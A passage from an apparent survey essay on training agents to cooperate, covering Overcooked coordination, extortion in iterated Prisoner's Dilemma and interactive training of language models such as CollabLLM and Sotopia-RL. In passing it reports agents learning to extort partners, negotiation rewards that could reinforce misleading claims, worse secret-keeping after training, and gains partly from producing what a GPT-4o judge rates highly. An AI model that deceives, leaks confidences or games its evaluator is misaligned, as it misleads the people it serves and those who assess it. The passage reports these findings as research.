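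A population like this also lacks partners who want something the designers didn't reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where cooks can make onion or tomato soup, but tomato soup takes many more moves. Partners trained only to earn points all cook onions. A person who dislikes onions might cook tomatoes anyway, and a Fictitious Co-Play agent then ruins the soup. Bratman's house painters could adjust to each other's wishes as long as their plans fitted together. This agent can adjust to a partner's skill and habits but has never had to adjust to their wishes.

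An agent trained with partners may not do the work its partner leaves undone, even when that work is part of the rewarded task. *PopGen* (2026) tested agents with partners that did only part of the cooking. One partner loaded the pot but never started it or served any soup. With this partner, a self-play agent fetched dishes about 22 times per game but never started the pot, so there was no soup to serve. A Fictitious Co-Play agent also served none. The agent that *PopGen* introduces sometimes started the pot and served 0.72 soups per game. When a partner served soup but never fetched onions, this agent put about five onions per game in the pot, while the self-play agent put in none.

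Other researchers have looked for better ways to vary the partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained partners to play badly with one another, so that different conventions didn't have to arise by chance. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people who played with the resulting agent scored higher on average than people who played with a human expert. The result is impressive, but it comes from one kitchen and was only just significant (p = 0.045). *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trained agents with varied imperfect partners and also got good results with people, though scores were generally lower than with other artificial agents.

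### When conventions have to come from people

An agent can learn to notice which way someone is going round a kitchen by playing with varied artificial partners, but it can't learn what people mean by a word this way. Where conventions are arbitrary and hard to pick up during a game, an agent probably needs records of people using them.

Carroll and colleagues describe Lerer and Peysakhovich's observational self-play, which combines practice with imitation of recorded players. The method assumes that those players have already settled on a workable convention, which the agent only has to copy. Carroll and colleagues didn't want to assume this about their own recorded cooks, who often played badly, so they used the recordings only to build a partner for the agent.

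Cicero, a program that researchers at Meta built in 2022 to play Diplomacy, also combined human records with planning. In this board game, players negotiate alliances and then all move at once. Cicero got its conventions, including those of negotiation, from the records and its strategy from planning. It therefore illustrates what records can contribute to a cooperative agent, but not whether records alone would be enough.

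### Many kitchens with one partner

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues suggested that self-play might lead to more general conventions if a single agent had to work in any kitchen. Jha and colleagues tested this idea, first in a very small game. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid with two green squares, and earn points only while they stand on different ones. In the fixed version, the squares are always in the same places, so an agent trained by self-play can learn "I go up and you go down", which fails with a partner that also learned to go up.

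If the starting positions and the squares change in every game, no such rule works. The agent needs a rule that depends on the situation, such as going to the square its partner isn't heading for. Separately trained agents are more likely to arrive at compatible rules of this kind. Jha and colleagues trained agents on these changing games, where each agent's only partners were copies of itself. They then paired separately trained agents in the fixed version, which had been left out of training.

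A perfect pair needs three steps to reach the squares, each costing a point, and then gains 2 points per agent in each of the remaining 97 steps. As a share of the 200 points that an agent would get by standing on its square from the start, this is

$$\frac{-3 + 97 \times 2}{200} = 0.955$$

The agents scored 0.931. Fictitious Co-Play agents did better than plain self-play agents in the fixed version, where both had trained, but failed when the squares moved. Jha and colleagues then built a generator that can produce about $10^{17}$ different Overcooked kitchens. When paired with people, agents trained across these kitchens scored higher than agents trained with a varied population, and people rated them the most cooperative partners.

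Practising with a copy of itself in varied situations can therefore teach an agent to cooperate with strangers, but *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game where varied situations weren't enough. Two agents have to meet at one of two places, and the places vary between games. Agents trained by self-play on many layouts coped well with new layouts but did worse with a new partner. A rule such as "meet at the place on the left" works on any layout, but only if the partner follows it too.

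Zhang and colleagues therefore vary both. They train a population of agents across many layouts and then have a new agent practise with that population, again across many layouts. If $S(\pi, \rho; m)$ is the average score of agent $\pi$ with partner $\rho$ in kitchen $m$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the things named below it, the methods differ only in what they vary:

| Method | What training maximises |
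|---|---|
| Self-play in one kitchen | $S(\pi, \pi; m_0)$ |
| Fictitious Co-Play | $\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\,[S(\pi, \rho; m_0)]$ |
| Self-play in many kitchens | $\mathbb{E}_{m}\,[S(\pi, \pi; m)]$ |
| Many partners in many kitchens | $\mathbb{E}_{m,\rho}\,[S(\pi, \rho; m)]$ |

In the meeting game, agents trained by self-play on many layouts scored about half as much as agents trained with the combined method when partners and layouts were new. In Overcooked, 73 people played with six kinds of agent in two kitchens. They scored highest with the agent trained by the combined method, and rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others.

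Jha and colleagues had also tried to vary both, with little success. Zhang and colleagues had their agent learn to predict what the kitchen would look like after its next action, as well as learn from the points. What happens next depends partly on the partner, so the agent has to anticipate the partner's move to some extent to predict well. Without this extra task, the agent did clearly worse with unfamiliar artificial partners. Prediction helps here as it does in a language model's pretraining, but this agent predicts situations that its own actions helped create.

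None of the kitchen experiments test whether agents can form a common goal, because the designers supply one by giving both cooks the same reward. The agents only have to learn how to pursue it together.

### Cooperation without a common reward

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, gave each agent a reward of its own. Their agents play 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with these points:

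| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 each | agent −1, partner 2 |
| Agent defects | agent 2, partner −1 | 0 each |

These payoffs amount to a simple exchange. Cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2. If $c$ is 1 when the agent cooperates and 0 when it defects, and $c'$ is the same for its partner, the agent's reward in a round is

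$$r = 2c' - c$$

Cooperating therefore pays only if it makes the partner cooperate more later.

A learning agent plays half its games with another learner. In the other half, its partner follows a fixed strategy defined by five random probabilities, which are the partner's chances of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent isn't told which kind of partner it has and can only find out from what the partner does.

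The best way to play depends on the partner. With a partner that cooperates first and then copies the agent's last move, always cooperating earns 100 points and always defecting earns 2. With a partner that always cooperates, always cooperating earns 100 and always defecting earns 200. Weis and colleagues trained agents only against fixed strategies and found that the agents learned to identify their partner in the early rounds and switch to the best response. The agents' parameters don't change during a game, so the agents adapt to the history of play, much as a language model adapts to a conversation.

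**Extortion.** A partner can steer an agent that adapts to whatever earns the most points. Suppose, for illustration, that the partner cooperates with probability 0.6 after the agent cooperates, and never after the agent defects. Each time the agent cooperates, it gives up 1 point and gets back $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ points on average in the next round. The agent therefore does best by always cooperating, and earns about 0.2 points per round. The extorting partner earns $2 - 0.6 = 1.4$, more than the 1 point it would get if both always cooperated.

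Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had learned to adapt and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, taking the larger share of the points. It earned about 0.9 points per round with one of the two learning methods they used and about 1.25 with the other.

**From extortion to cooperation.** When two extorting agents play each other, each earns more by cooperating. In the example, each gets back 1.2 points for every point it gives up to cooperate, so training makes both cooperate more. If one now cooperates 80% of the time after the other has cooperated, the other gets back 1.6 points for every point it gives up, so it has a stronger reason to cooperate. If this continues until both always cooperate, each earns 1 point per round.

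This depends on both agents continuing to change. If two agents always followed the 0.6 rule, a chance defection by one would make the other defect, and both would soon defect permanently. In the experiment, the two extorting agents first pushed each other towards cooperation within each game, and parameter updates then strengthened the tendency from game to game. With one of the learning methods, some pairs later returned to mutual defection.

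When agents train with the full mixture of partners, the fixed strategies force them to keep adapting. This leaves them open to extortion by other learners, and the mutual extortion moves them towards cooperation. With both learning methods, the agents ended up cooperating with each other.

### What happened without the varied partners

Weis and colleagues changed the training in two ways, and in both cases the agents ended up defecting. In one variant, both agents did worse when each was told at the start of a game who its partner was. Each agent received either the five probabilities of a fixed strategy or a signal that its partner was another learner, so it no longer had to work out how to respond from its partner's moves. According to Weis and colleagues, the agents therefore didn't develop the general habit of adapting that extortion, and therefore cooperation, depends on.

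In the other variant, the learners played only with another learner, never with the fixed strategies. The interpretation of this variant depends on the learning method. In one method, a small network first learns to predict 200,000 recorded games between random fixed strategies. It then plays real games, choosing moves by simulating the next 15 rounds and favouring those that lead to more points, and learns from the results. For this method, Weis and colleagues also replaced the recorded games with games of purely random moves, in which neither player responds to the other. The agents thus lost both their varied partners and their useful records, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

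The other method is ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses no recorded games, so removing the fixed partners changed nothing else. Those agents also ended up defecting, which is better evidence that varied partners matter. No variant kept the informative recordings and removed only the varied partners. That comparison would show whether agents that had learned from recordings how different players respond still need to play with such players themselves.

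Weis and colleagues suggest that language models might learn to cooperate in the same way, because they are trained on text about many kinds of behaviour and already adapt to what is in their context. The researchers didn't test this. Their networks are tiny, and their agents can only choose between two moves.

These agents don't have a shared goal either. Each learns to maximise its own points, and cooperates because its partner responds in a way that earns it more of them. Partway through training, the agents mostly defected when they identified a partner as using a fixed strategy that didn't return cooperation. The highest-scoring response to a partner that always cooperates is to defect in every round, whereas GPT-4 cooperated with such a partner to the end. A delivery robot that had learned to cooperate only the way these agents do would wait for Mara if leaving would put it at a disadvantage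 later, but would have no reason to wait if she could do nothing about its leaving.

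## Language models trained through interaction and tested with people

The agents in the kitchens and the Prisoner's Dilemma started with no information about people, so they had to learn everything through practice. A language model's training text already includes many examples of misunderstandings and how people cleared them up. Practice may only need to teach the model when to use what it learned from that text.

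In three recent experiments, small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters received further training that involved a partner in some way. All three models could already act as assistants, so the experiments show what such training adds to earlier post-training, not what it would add to a base model.

### Rewarding a reply for what follows it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually rewards each answer on its own. This gives a model little reason to ask a question, because an attempt at an answer looks more helpful. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded each reply from Llama 3.1 8B based on how well the conversation went afterwards.

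The partner was GPT-4o-mini, playing a user with a hidden goal, such as an article that the user would be happy with. Its instructions told it to be vague at first, to save effort and to make occasional mistakes. To score a reply, the researchers simulated three ways the conversation could continue from it, each for up to two more turns. A conversation $t$ with a user whose goal is $g$ scores

$$R(t, g) = S(t, g) - \min(\lambda N(t),\, 1) + J(t)$$

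where $S$ measures success, for example whether the final code passes its tests. $N$ is the number of tokens the user has to read and write, and $\lambda$ is the price of each. $J$ is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was. If $h$ is the conversation so far, the reward for a reply $m$ is the average score over the possible continuations $f$:

$$\text{reward}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\,[R(h + m + f,\; g)]$$

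In one of their examples, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words with NLTK, a programming toolkit for processing language. The untrained model writes the code at once. Without being asked, it also converts the text to lower case and removes common words such as "the". The user objects, but the final code still removes the common words and fails. The trained model first asks which method of splitting the user prefers and how to handle errors, and its code passes all the tests.

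The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic, except that $\lambda$ is 0.0005, as in the coding task. Suppose that writing code at once leads to conversations of 1,400 tokens, and asking first to conversations of 1,000:

| First reply | Code passes in | Average success | Length penalty | Judge's rating | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code at once | 1 of 3 continuations | 0.33 | −0.70 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
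| Asks first | 2 of 3 continuations | 0.67 | −0.50 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

A reward for immediate success would give both replies zero, since the first contains wrong code and the second asks a question without giving any code. When Wu and colleagues scored the two real replies for helpfulness alone, the one with the wrong code received the higher score. The question scored much higher only when the reward took later turns into account.

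They treat a reply as an intervention, in Ortega and colleagues' sense. A recorded conversation shows only what followed the reply that was given, so the simulator generates what might have followed a different one. This continuation may differ from what a person would have said.

### Practice or better examples

*CollabLLM* is the closest of the three experiments to the Atari comparison, in which two learners had the same data but only one produced it. Wu and colleagues first had GPT-4o talk to the simulated user and used the look-ahead reward to select its best replies. They trained one version of Llama to imitate these replies and another to prefer them to worse ones, so both versions learned from records of GPT-4o's conversations. In a second stage of training, each version talked to the simulated user directly.

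| Version | Documents (similarity to goal) | Code that passes | Maths problems solved | Interactivity on documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46 |
| Prompted to ask and suggest | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62 |
| Imitation of recorded replies | 35.2 | 11.7% | 13.5% | 68 |
| Imitation, then practice | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% | 78 |
| Recorded preferences | 36.4 | 12.3% | 15.5% | 82 |
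| Recorded preferences, then practice | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92 |

Practice after imitation improved documents and code about as much as the imitation had, but it didn't help with mathematics. Practice after training on preferences added at most one point on any of the three tasks. The mathematics scores come from 200 problems, so the rise from 15.5% to 16.5% is a difference of two problems.

Even these differences can't be credited to interaction alone. The versions with practice had more training, and they learned from their own replies, while the others learned from GPT-4o's. A fair comparison would have given the imitating model a second round of training on recorded conversations too. Interaction had also improved the recorded conversations, because the researchers chose the replies by simulating what would happen next.

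Prompting the model to ask questions and make suggestions, with no extra training, did nearly as well as imitation on every task. The model could evidently already ask useful questions but seldom did so without encouragement. Similarly, the models in *SimpleToM* could infer what a character knew but used that inference only after a reminder.

All these scores are low. Wu and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.5% over the best untrained version, but this is a relative gain. For code, the share of problems solved rose from 11% to 13%.

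### When to ask

The number of questions a model asks is a poor measure of how well it checks its understanding, because asking about everything is nearly as tiresome as never asking. Wu and colleagues tested the version trained on coding problems, without further training, on Abg-CoQA, a different collection of questions. Some of these were ambiguous and called for a clarifying question, while the rest had a clear answer.

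Subtracting how often a model asks about clear questions from how often it asks about ambiguous ones shows whether it asks in the right places. The percentages follow from the accuracies that Wu and colleagues report:

| Model | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Asks when it is clear | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% | 11.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 16.3% | 9.6% | 6.7 points |
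| Llama 3.1 8B, after practice | 52.8% | 27.7% | 25.2 points |

The training therefore carried over to a new kind of task, and it did more than make the model ask more often. But the trained model still failed to ask about almost half of the ambiguous questions, and it asked unnecessarily about more than a quarter of the clear ones. GPT-4o still scored slightly higher on macro F1, which combines the two kinds of error differently (56.6 against 55.1).

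Abg-CoQA counts an unnecessary clarifying question and a missed one as equal mistakes, but for a delivery robot, the right balance between them would depend on the consequences. Unnecessarily asking Mara "Are you at the north gate?" takes a few seconds of her time, whereas failing to ask when the question is needed could mean she doesn't get her parcel.

### Credit in hindsight

The simulated users in *CollabLLM* shared the assistant's goal. In SOTOPIA, a role-play environment for language models, two characters each have a private goal, and the scenes include negotiation and persuasion as well as collaboration. *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to do well in these scenes.

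They began with conversations that GPT-4o had with itself. GPT-4o then read each finished conversation, rated how far a character had achieved its goal, and judged how much each of the character's lines had contributed. If $G$ is the rating of the whole conversation and $A$, between 0 and 1, is the share of credit for a line, the line scores

$$r = G \times A$$

A line with two thirds of the credit scores 6 in a conversation rated 9, but only 2 in a conversation rated 3. GPT-4o also scored each line for how well it maintained the relationship and how much it helped the character learn something new. The researchers rescaled and averaged the three scores, then trained a reward model to predict this average from the conversation up to that line.

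Qwen first learned to imitate GPT-4o's side of such conversations. It then wrote its own lines, and the reward model scored each one immediately. Training treated every line as a separate one-turn task, so the score didn't depend on how a partner replied. Yu and colleagues describe this as learning through social interaction, but partners' reactions affected the reward only through the recorded conversations.

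On SOTOPIA's 14 hardest scenes, with GPT-4o as the judge, the model trained only to imitate scored 6.76 out of 10 for achieving its goal, and the fully trained model scored 7.81. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interaction either, because the second training stage added GPT-4o's ratings as well as practice.

Yu and colleagues repeated the training with ratings that GPT-4o had given during the conversation, without seeing how it ended. The model practised in the same way but scored 6.69, no better than plain imitation. Practising its own lines helped only when the feedback reflected what had happened after similar lines, and the model could get this information from records. This result is more encouraging for learning from records than the Atari experiment, in which the passive agent failed because its records never covered its own mistakes. Here the reward model estimated scores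 for lines that nobody had said.

The results are weaker evidence about cooperation, since each character pursued its own goal. Yu and colleagues note that a misleading claim can help a negotiator get a better deal, and a reward for reaching the goal would reinforce such a claim. But honest and friendly behaviour may also help a negotiator reach its goals. A version rewarded only for maintaining the relationship scored 7.24 on its goals, about the same as the 7.21 of a version rewarded only for reaching them.

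The training also made the agent worse at keeping secrets. Across all 90 scenes, its score for this, where 0 is best, fell from −0.09 with imitation to −0.61. The reward covered learning new things and getting on with the partner but not keeping secrets, so training this way may make an agent more pleasant to talk to but more likely to reveal what it is told in confidence.

People who read the conversations saw a smaller improvement than GPT-4o did. The comparison is with an earlier method, which trains a model to imitate its own more successful conversations:

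| Training | GPT-4o's rating | People's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of successful conversations | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Reward for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Reward for goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 |

The full method scored 0.97 points higher than the earlier one when GPT-4o rated them, and 0.48 points higher when people did. Adding relationship and knowledge to the reward raised GPT-4o's ratings by 0.60 points but people's by only 0.09. The reward was also based on GPT-4o's ratings, so part of the improvement probably came from learning to produce what GPT-4o rates highly.

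### Learning from a partner's thoughts

A third experiment gave the learner access to what its partner was thinking, which neither text nor conversation normally provides. In *ToM2Vec*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on games including Overcooked, the kitchen game in which self-play agents developed their private conventions.

The partner in training was a copy of the same model. In a given position, the partner wrote out its reasoning about what to do. The researchers recorded its internal state at ten points in this text, from the first word to the last. Meanwhile the learner, which couldn't see the partner's reasoning, had to produce ten internal states of its own. These are the "theory-of-mind tokens", although they are lists of numbers and not words. Training made them resemble the partner's states. If $\hat{z}_k$ is the learner's $k$-th state and $z_k$ the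 partner's, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \frac{1}{10} \sum_{k=1}^{10} \cos(\hat{z}_k, z_k)$$

The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction, so a perfect match on all ten gives zero. In a real game, the learner produces its ten states and then reasons and acts with them in its context.

The training included no reward for winning, and it was hardly interactive because nobody responded to the learner's own moves. But the data was unusually good. Bender and Koller objected that a language model never sees an expression paired with the intent behind it, but here the learner sees a situation paired with the partner's actual thoughts about it, which people rarely record.

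In three Overcooked kitchens, the trained model and an untrained partner scored 106.7 on average, compared with 94.7 for two untrained models. A model that was told what its partner was about to do scored 117.7, so the training produced about half the gain that this information did. Prompting the model to think about its partner raised the score only to 96.4. Training the model to describe the partner's reasoning in words raised the score to 97.6, though the information came from the same source. Sivakumaran and colleagues think a description in words commits the model to one guess, while the numerical states can keep several possibilities open.

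The improvement carried over to partners the model had never trained with. On average, the trained model scored 17.3 points more than the untrained one with GPT-5.4 as its partner, and 8.3 points more with Gemma 4, a smaller open model. All the partners were language models, and the model was trained on positions from the same games it was tested on, so the results don't show whether the skill would carry over to people or to a new game.

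Results in the other games were weaker. In a negotiation between several parties, the share of deals rose from 62% to 71%. Sivakumaran and colleagues' own statistical tests show no significant difference from any of the alternatives (p = 0.078 against the untrained model), although they call the result a significant improvement over all of them. In Hanabi, the trained model scored 11.3 out of 25 and the untrained one 8.9, a significant difference. The version that learned to describe its partner in words scored 10.6, too close to 11.3 to tell the two apart.

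Some evidence suggests that the model learned about its partner and not just about kitchens. It chose the partner's next action correctly from six possible answers 64.0% of the time, up from 55.3%. Its accuracy on questions about what the partner believed the model was trying to do rose from 41.7% to 52.3%. Here, the model got better at both representing its partner and acting on that representation, although nothing in the training rewarded the acting.

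### Do people notice?

In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that do better on theory-of-mind tests are better to work with. They tried four ways of improving GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. Two were prompts, one telling the model to anticipate what the user would need next and the other to work out what the user knew. The other two were supervised training and reinforcement learning, both on theory-of-mind stories rewritten in the first person. The researchers couldn't apply reinforcement learning to GPT-4o.

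Nobody talked to the models during this training, so the study tests whether skill learned from stories transfers to conversation. It did not transfer to practical tasks. With simulated users, no version improved significantly at answering exam questions, writing code or editing documents. Supervised training on stories lowered Llama's score on physics questions from 74.8% to 68.2%.

Results were somewhat better in simulated conversations about emotional problems. On one of the two tests, either prompt raised GPT-4o's overall rating from 7.37 to 7.58. Both kinds of training lowered Llama's rating for ethical conduct, by up to 0.4 points.

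Gong and colleagues then recruited 100 people online. Each chose a personal problem from a list that included a job crisis and academic pressure, and discussed it for three rounds with versions of one of the two models. In every round, the participant ranked the anonymous replies of all the versions, and the conversation continued from the favourite. With four versions of GPT-4o and five of Llama, people choosing at random would give average ranks of 2.5 and 3, and a lower rank is better:

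| Version | GPT-4o, average rank | Llama, average rank | Llama, ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.53 | 3.09 | 19.2% |
| Prompted to anticipate needs | 2.48 | 2.97 | 23.8% |
| Prompted to consider what the user knows | 2.43 | 2.88 | 23.2% |
| Supervised training on stories | 2.56 | 2.98 | 22.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on stories | not tested | 3.08 | 11.3% |

The differences were far from significant (p = 0.52 for GPT-4o and 0.94 for Llama). Agreement among participants, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.015 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for Llama. Reinforcement learning had raised Llama's accuracy on one set of false-belief stories from 60.5% to 80.6%, but participants ranked that version (last row) first least often.

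The design may have hidden real differences between the versions. Every version continued from the same favourite reply, so the study could not test whether any of them would make a conversation go better over several rounds. People also ranked replies only in conversations about personal problems. Gong and colleagues left out practical tasks because they considered simulations already reliable for measuring those, which is debatable when the simulated partner is a language model.

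Wu and colleagues had each of their 201 participants, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, work with only one of three models: the untrained Llama, a version prompted to ask questions, or a version trained with look-ahead rewards. Each participant wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement over at least eight turns. Of those who used the trained model, 56.9% rated their document very good, compared with 39.3% of those who used the untrained one. Users of the trained model also finished 10.4% sooner than users of the untrained model and 15.6% sooner than users of the prompted one.

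The time saved is more convincing than the ratings, since a model could earn high ratings just by being lively. In the simulations, the prompted version needed fewer words than the untrained one to help with a document, but people took longer with it. One participant complained that it kept asking the same questions "over and over". Prompting the model to ask questions evidently wasn't enough, and the trained model chose better ones.

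People thus noticed a difference when models were trained on conversations, but not when they were trained on stories. The partner may not be the reason, since the two studies gave people different tasks and measured different things. Wu and colleagues also didn't have participants try a version trained only on recorded conversations. In the simulations, such versions already showed much of the improvement, and people might have liked them just as well.

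### When the partner is another language model

A learner that practises with simulated users may learn what works with language models rather than what works with people. Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents had a similar problem, as they did very well with copies of themselves but got in people's way. Simulated users are a less extreme case than copies, because they can be a different model instructed to behave like a person.

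The results of *Sotopia-RL* with different partners give some support to this worry. Yu and colleagues tested the trained model and the imitating model with five partners, and GPT-4o judged how well each achieved its goals:

| Partner | Imitation only | Full training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.91 | 7.39 | 1.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B imitating GPT-4o | 6.76 | 7.75 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.88 | 7.64 | 0.76 |
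| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.00 | 6.38 | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.54 | 6.71 | 0.17 |

Yu and colleagues conclude from the gains with all five partners that the model learned real social skills and didn't merely adapt to one partner. But the gains were largest with GPT-4o, whose conversations had supplied the training data, and with its imitator. They were smallest with two models from other developers. With Claude, the average over all the qualities the judge rated fell slightly, from 3.35 to 3.24. Five partners are too few to establish a pattern, and Claude may simply be harder to persuade, but these results are what one would expect if part of the skill was knowing how GPT-4o talks.

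Unlike people, the simulated user in *CollabLLM* never ignores a question or gives up in annoyance, because its instructions tell it to provide the necessary information whenever the assistant asks for details. The reward directly penalizes a question only for its length. In the coding task, a question and answer totaling 60 tokens lower the reward by 60 × 0.0005 = 0.03, while working code adds 1. Asking a question therefore raises the expected reward if it increases the chance of success by more than three percentage points. The judge's instructions further encourage questions by reserving the top interactivity rating for an assistant that "asks all relevant questions".

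A model trained with such a partner would probably ask too many questions, and this one did. It asked for clarification on about 28% of the clear questions in Abg-CoQA, and one participant complained of having to repeat information already given. A real customer who has told the robot twice that she is at the north gate might stop replying, but the model never trained with a user who did that.

The simulated user also has a fixed goal, because it has the finished article and can compare each draft with it. People often discover what they want as they write. One participant praised the trained model for "making you think of things you never thought of". A user with a fixed goal can't benefit in this way, and a reward based on that goal can't measure the benefit.

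Wu and colleagues defend simulation on the grounds that collecting several continuations of every conversation from people would cost too much. A more basic reason to simulate users is that look-ahead training compares how the same user would respond to different replies, and a person who has read one reply can't respond to another as if they had never seen the first. People could take part in training, but each could supply only one continuation of a given conversation.

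A model that had practised only with GPT-4o-mini helped people finish sooner, so at least some of what it learned wasn't specific to language models. This answers the objection better than changing the judge or adding more simulated partners, as Yu and colleagues did, because those checks wouldn't detect a habit that all language models share.
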